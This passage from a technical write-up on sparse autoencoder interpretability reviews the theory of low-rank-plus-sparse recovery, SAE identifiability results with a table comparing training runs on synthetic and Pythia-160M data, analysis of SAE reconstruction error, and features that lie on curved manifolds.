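C · (number of nonzero entries in S + Nr) · (log N)²

where C is an unspecified constant. The proof also assumes PCP's usual conditions, with random positions and signs for the errors.

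Suppose the hidden matrix had one column for each of our 16,384 features, 64 active features per token and a background of rank 16. The theorem would require about 1.1 billion × C measurements, while M has 230 million entries. Its setting also doesn't match superposition, because the theorem's measurements mix all tokens, whereas D acts on each token separately and in the same way.

*Robust Subspace Clustering with Compressed Data* (2018) is closer to this setting because it applies one matrix to every sample of L + S. If we already know how the background varies over the tokens, finding the features is ordinary sparse recovery. The number of coordinates then only has to be at least a constant times the average number of active features, and here it is 36 times as large (2,304 coordinates for 64 features). Most of the difficulty therefore comes from having to find the background at the same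 time.

*Compressed sensing of low-rank plus sparse matrices* (2020) addresses the earlier problem that a best split may not exist. It proves that if μ < √(Nd)/(r√s), where s is the number of nonzero entries in S, then the set of possible sums L + S is closed, so a best approximation exists. At rank 16 with 0.1% of the entries nonzero, the bound allows μ up to about 2.

### Learning the dictionary as well

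In practice, the dictionary D is unknown. PCA can't find it, because D has more directions than there are coordinates and PCA returns at most as many directions as coordinates. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore recommends learning a larger dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An unknown background of rank r is equivalent to r extra dictionary directions whose codes are nonzero on nearly every token, so whether these directions count as features or background depends only on the penalties.

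Recovery can fail even without a background. Cui and colleagues analyse an SAE with no biases whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They show that it generally fails to recover the true features unless these are so sparse that at most one is active at a time. In that limit, the correct weights are the unique optimum when the SAE has as many latents as there are features. Their examples overstate how much of the failure is due to the SAE, though, because the activation doesn't determine the feature strengths in these examples, as with the three directions above.

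*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under a particular statistical model, a training method that adapts the SAE's biases recovers all the features, even when they outnumber the coordinates.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for less than the true features. They want two training runs to agree on the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. They prove that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough, because for some dictionaries, different encoders reconstruct the data equally well with different active features. Their positive theorem has three main assumptions:

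- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation to within a small error.
- The dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of codes on the features active in any pair of tokens. This resembles the restricted isometry condition, but applies only to combinations that occur in the data.
- The features occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The two runs' dictionaries and codes then agree more closely as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The third assumption requires that some pairs of tokens have no active features in common, which rules out a background direction that is active on every token. One would have to remove such a direction before applying the theorem.

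Nelson and colleagues tested several changes to the standard TopK SAE. Signed codes let one latent represent both directions along a line. A penalty keeps features that might occur together close to perpendicular, and an encoder searches for codes in five iterative steps. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. The table compares pairs of training runs. "Dictionary" is the average cosine similarity of matched directions, and "codes" is the number of active features two runs share divided by the number active in either.

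| SAE | Synthetic data: dictionary | Synthetic data: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Signed codes | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Signed codes, penalty and five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The synthetic data came from 4,096 independent random directions in 768 dimensions, so near-perfect recovery is possible when the model is correct. On real activations, the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, but real activations may also not be sparse sums of fixed directions. A score of 0.40 means that two standard SAEs share roughly 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. In anomaly detection, one run could therefore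 flag a token for a feature that another run doesn't find there.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an argument against iterative encoders. A network processes its activations with linear maps and simple nonlinear functions, so it may be unable to use features that only an iterative solver can find.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden discrete concepts generate the text. It proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's final representation is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context. This supports the linear directions used in sparse codes but not their sparsity, because an absent concept has a large negative log-probability, not a log-probability of zero.

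### Linear paths and what SAEs leave out

When the dictionary is unknown, the background can be given a separate path. In the bypass SAE of Delisle and Tan, a linear path carries part of the activation, and the SAE receives only Q(x − μ), where μ here is the mean activation and Q is a fixed matrix. The low-rank bottleneck of Deng and colleagues has the same purpose. Both designs resemble M = L + ZD, but neither comes with a theorem that the two paths will correctly separate L from ZD.

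The errors of ordinary SAEs suggest that a linear path could capture some of what an SAE misses. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the difference between an activation and its reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It fitted a linear map from the activation to this error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70–95% of the variance in most cases. Neither prediction would work if the errors were random noise.

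A low-rank background that an SAE failed to learn would produce errors of this kind, because projecting onto a subspace is a linear operation. Rare features that the SAE has no latents for might also produce them. Engels and colleagues didn't restrict the rank of their linear map, so its success fits either explanation. The linearly predictable share of the error was smaller for wider SAEs, which fits the missing-features explanation. But when they extrapolated the trend, some linear error remained even at very large widths, which fits a dense component better.

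The rest of the error is harder to explain. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew with the number of active latents held fixed. New SAEs trained on it reconstructed it poorly, and their features were less interpretable. A better search for the codes reduced it only slightly. Inserting it into the model raised the prediction loss in proportion to its size. The tokens that small SAEs reconstructed worst were also the worst for large ones. An unusually large error can therefore reflect a type of text that SAEs generally reconstruct badly, and isn't by itself evidence of an anomaly.

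### Features that fill a plane

Some of what SAEs represent poorly may not be single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) found that in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie around a circle and colours lie on a curved surface. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens towards "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use this geometry.

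Their model treats an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few active curves or surfaces. Each shape lies in its own low-dimensional subspace. In ordinary superposition, every shape is a line. An SAE captures a shape if the same small group of latents reconstructs all of it. For a shape in a k-dimensional subspace, an ideal sparse decoder does this if the SAE reconstructs the shape well, k dictionary directions span the subspace, and every two dictionary directions have a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). Our random dictionary, with θ = 0.12, would meet the last requirement for k up to 4.

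Trained SAEs often do something else, such as tiling a shape, with different latents responding to different parts of it, or spreading it over many redundant latents. In a synthetic test with 128 coordinates and 512 latents, the SAEs captured shapes best when about four latents were active per input. Bhalla and colleagues could still recover the shapes by grouping latents that tended to fire together or to exclude one another.

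Part of the disagreement between training runs could arise because a plane has infinitely many equally good pairs of axes. The choice of axes also brings back a milder form of PCP's dependence on coordinates. Suppose the dictionary contains k perpendicular directions for a k-dimensional feature. An activation of length a then adds between λa and λa√k to the objective, depending on its direction relative to those axes. For a circle in a plane, this penalty varies by at most 41%, whereas PCP's penalty for a single direction in 2,304 coordinates can vary by a factor of 48. Penalising the length of each group of codes, as Outlier Pursuit does with rows, would remove this variation, but it requires knowing which directions belong together.
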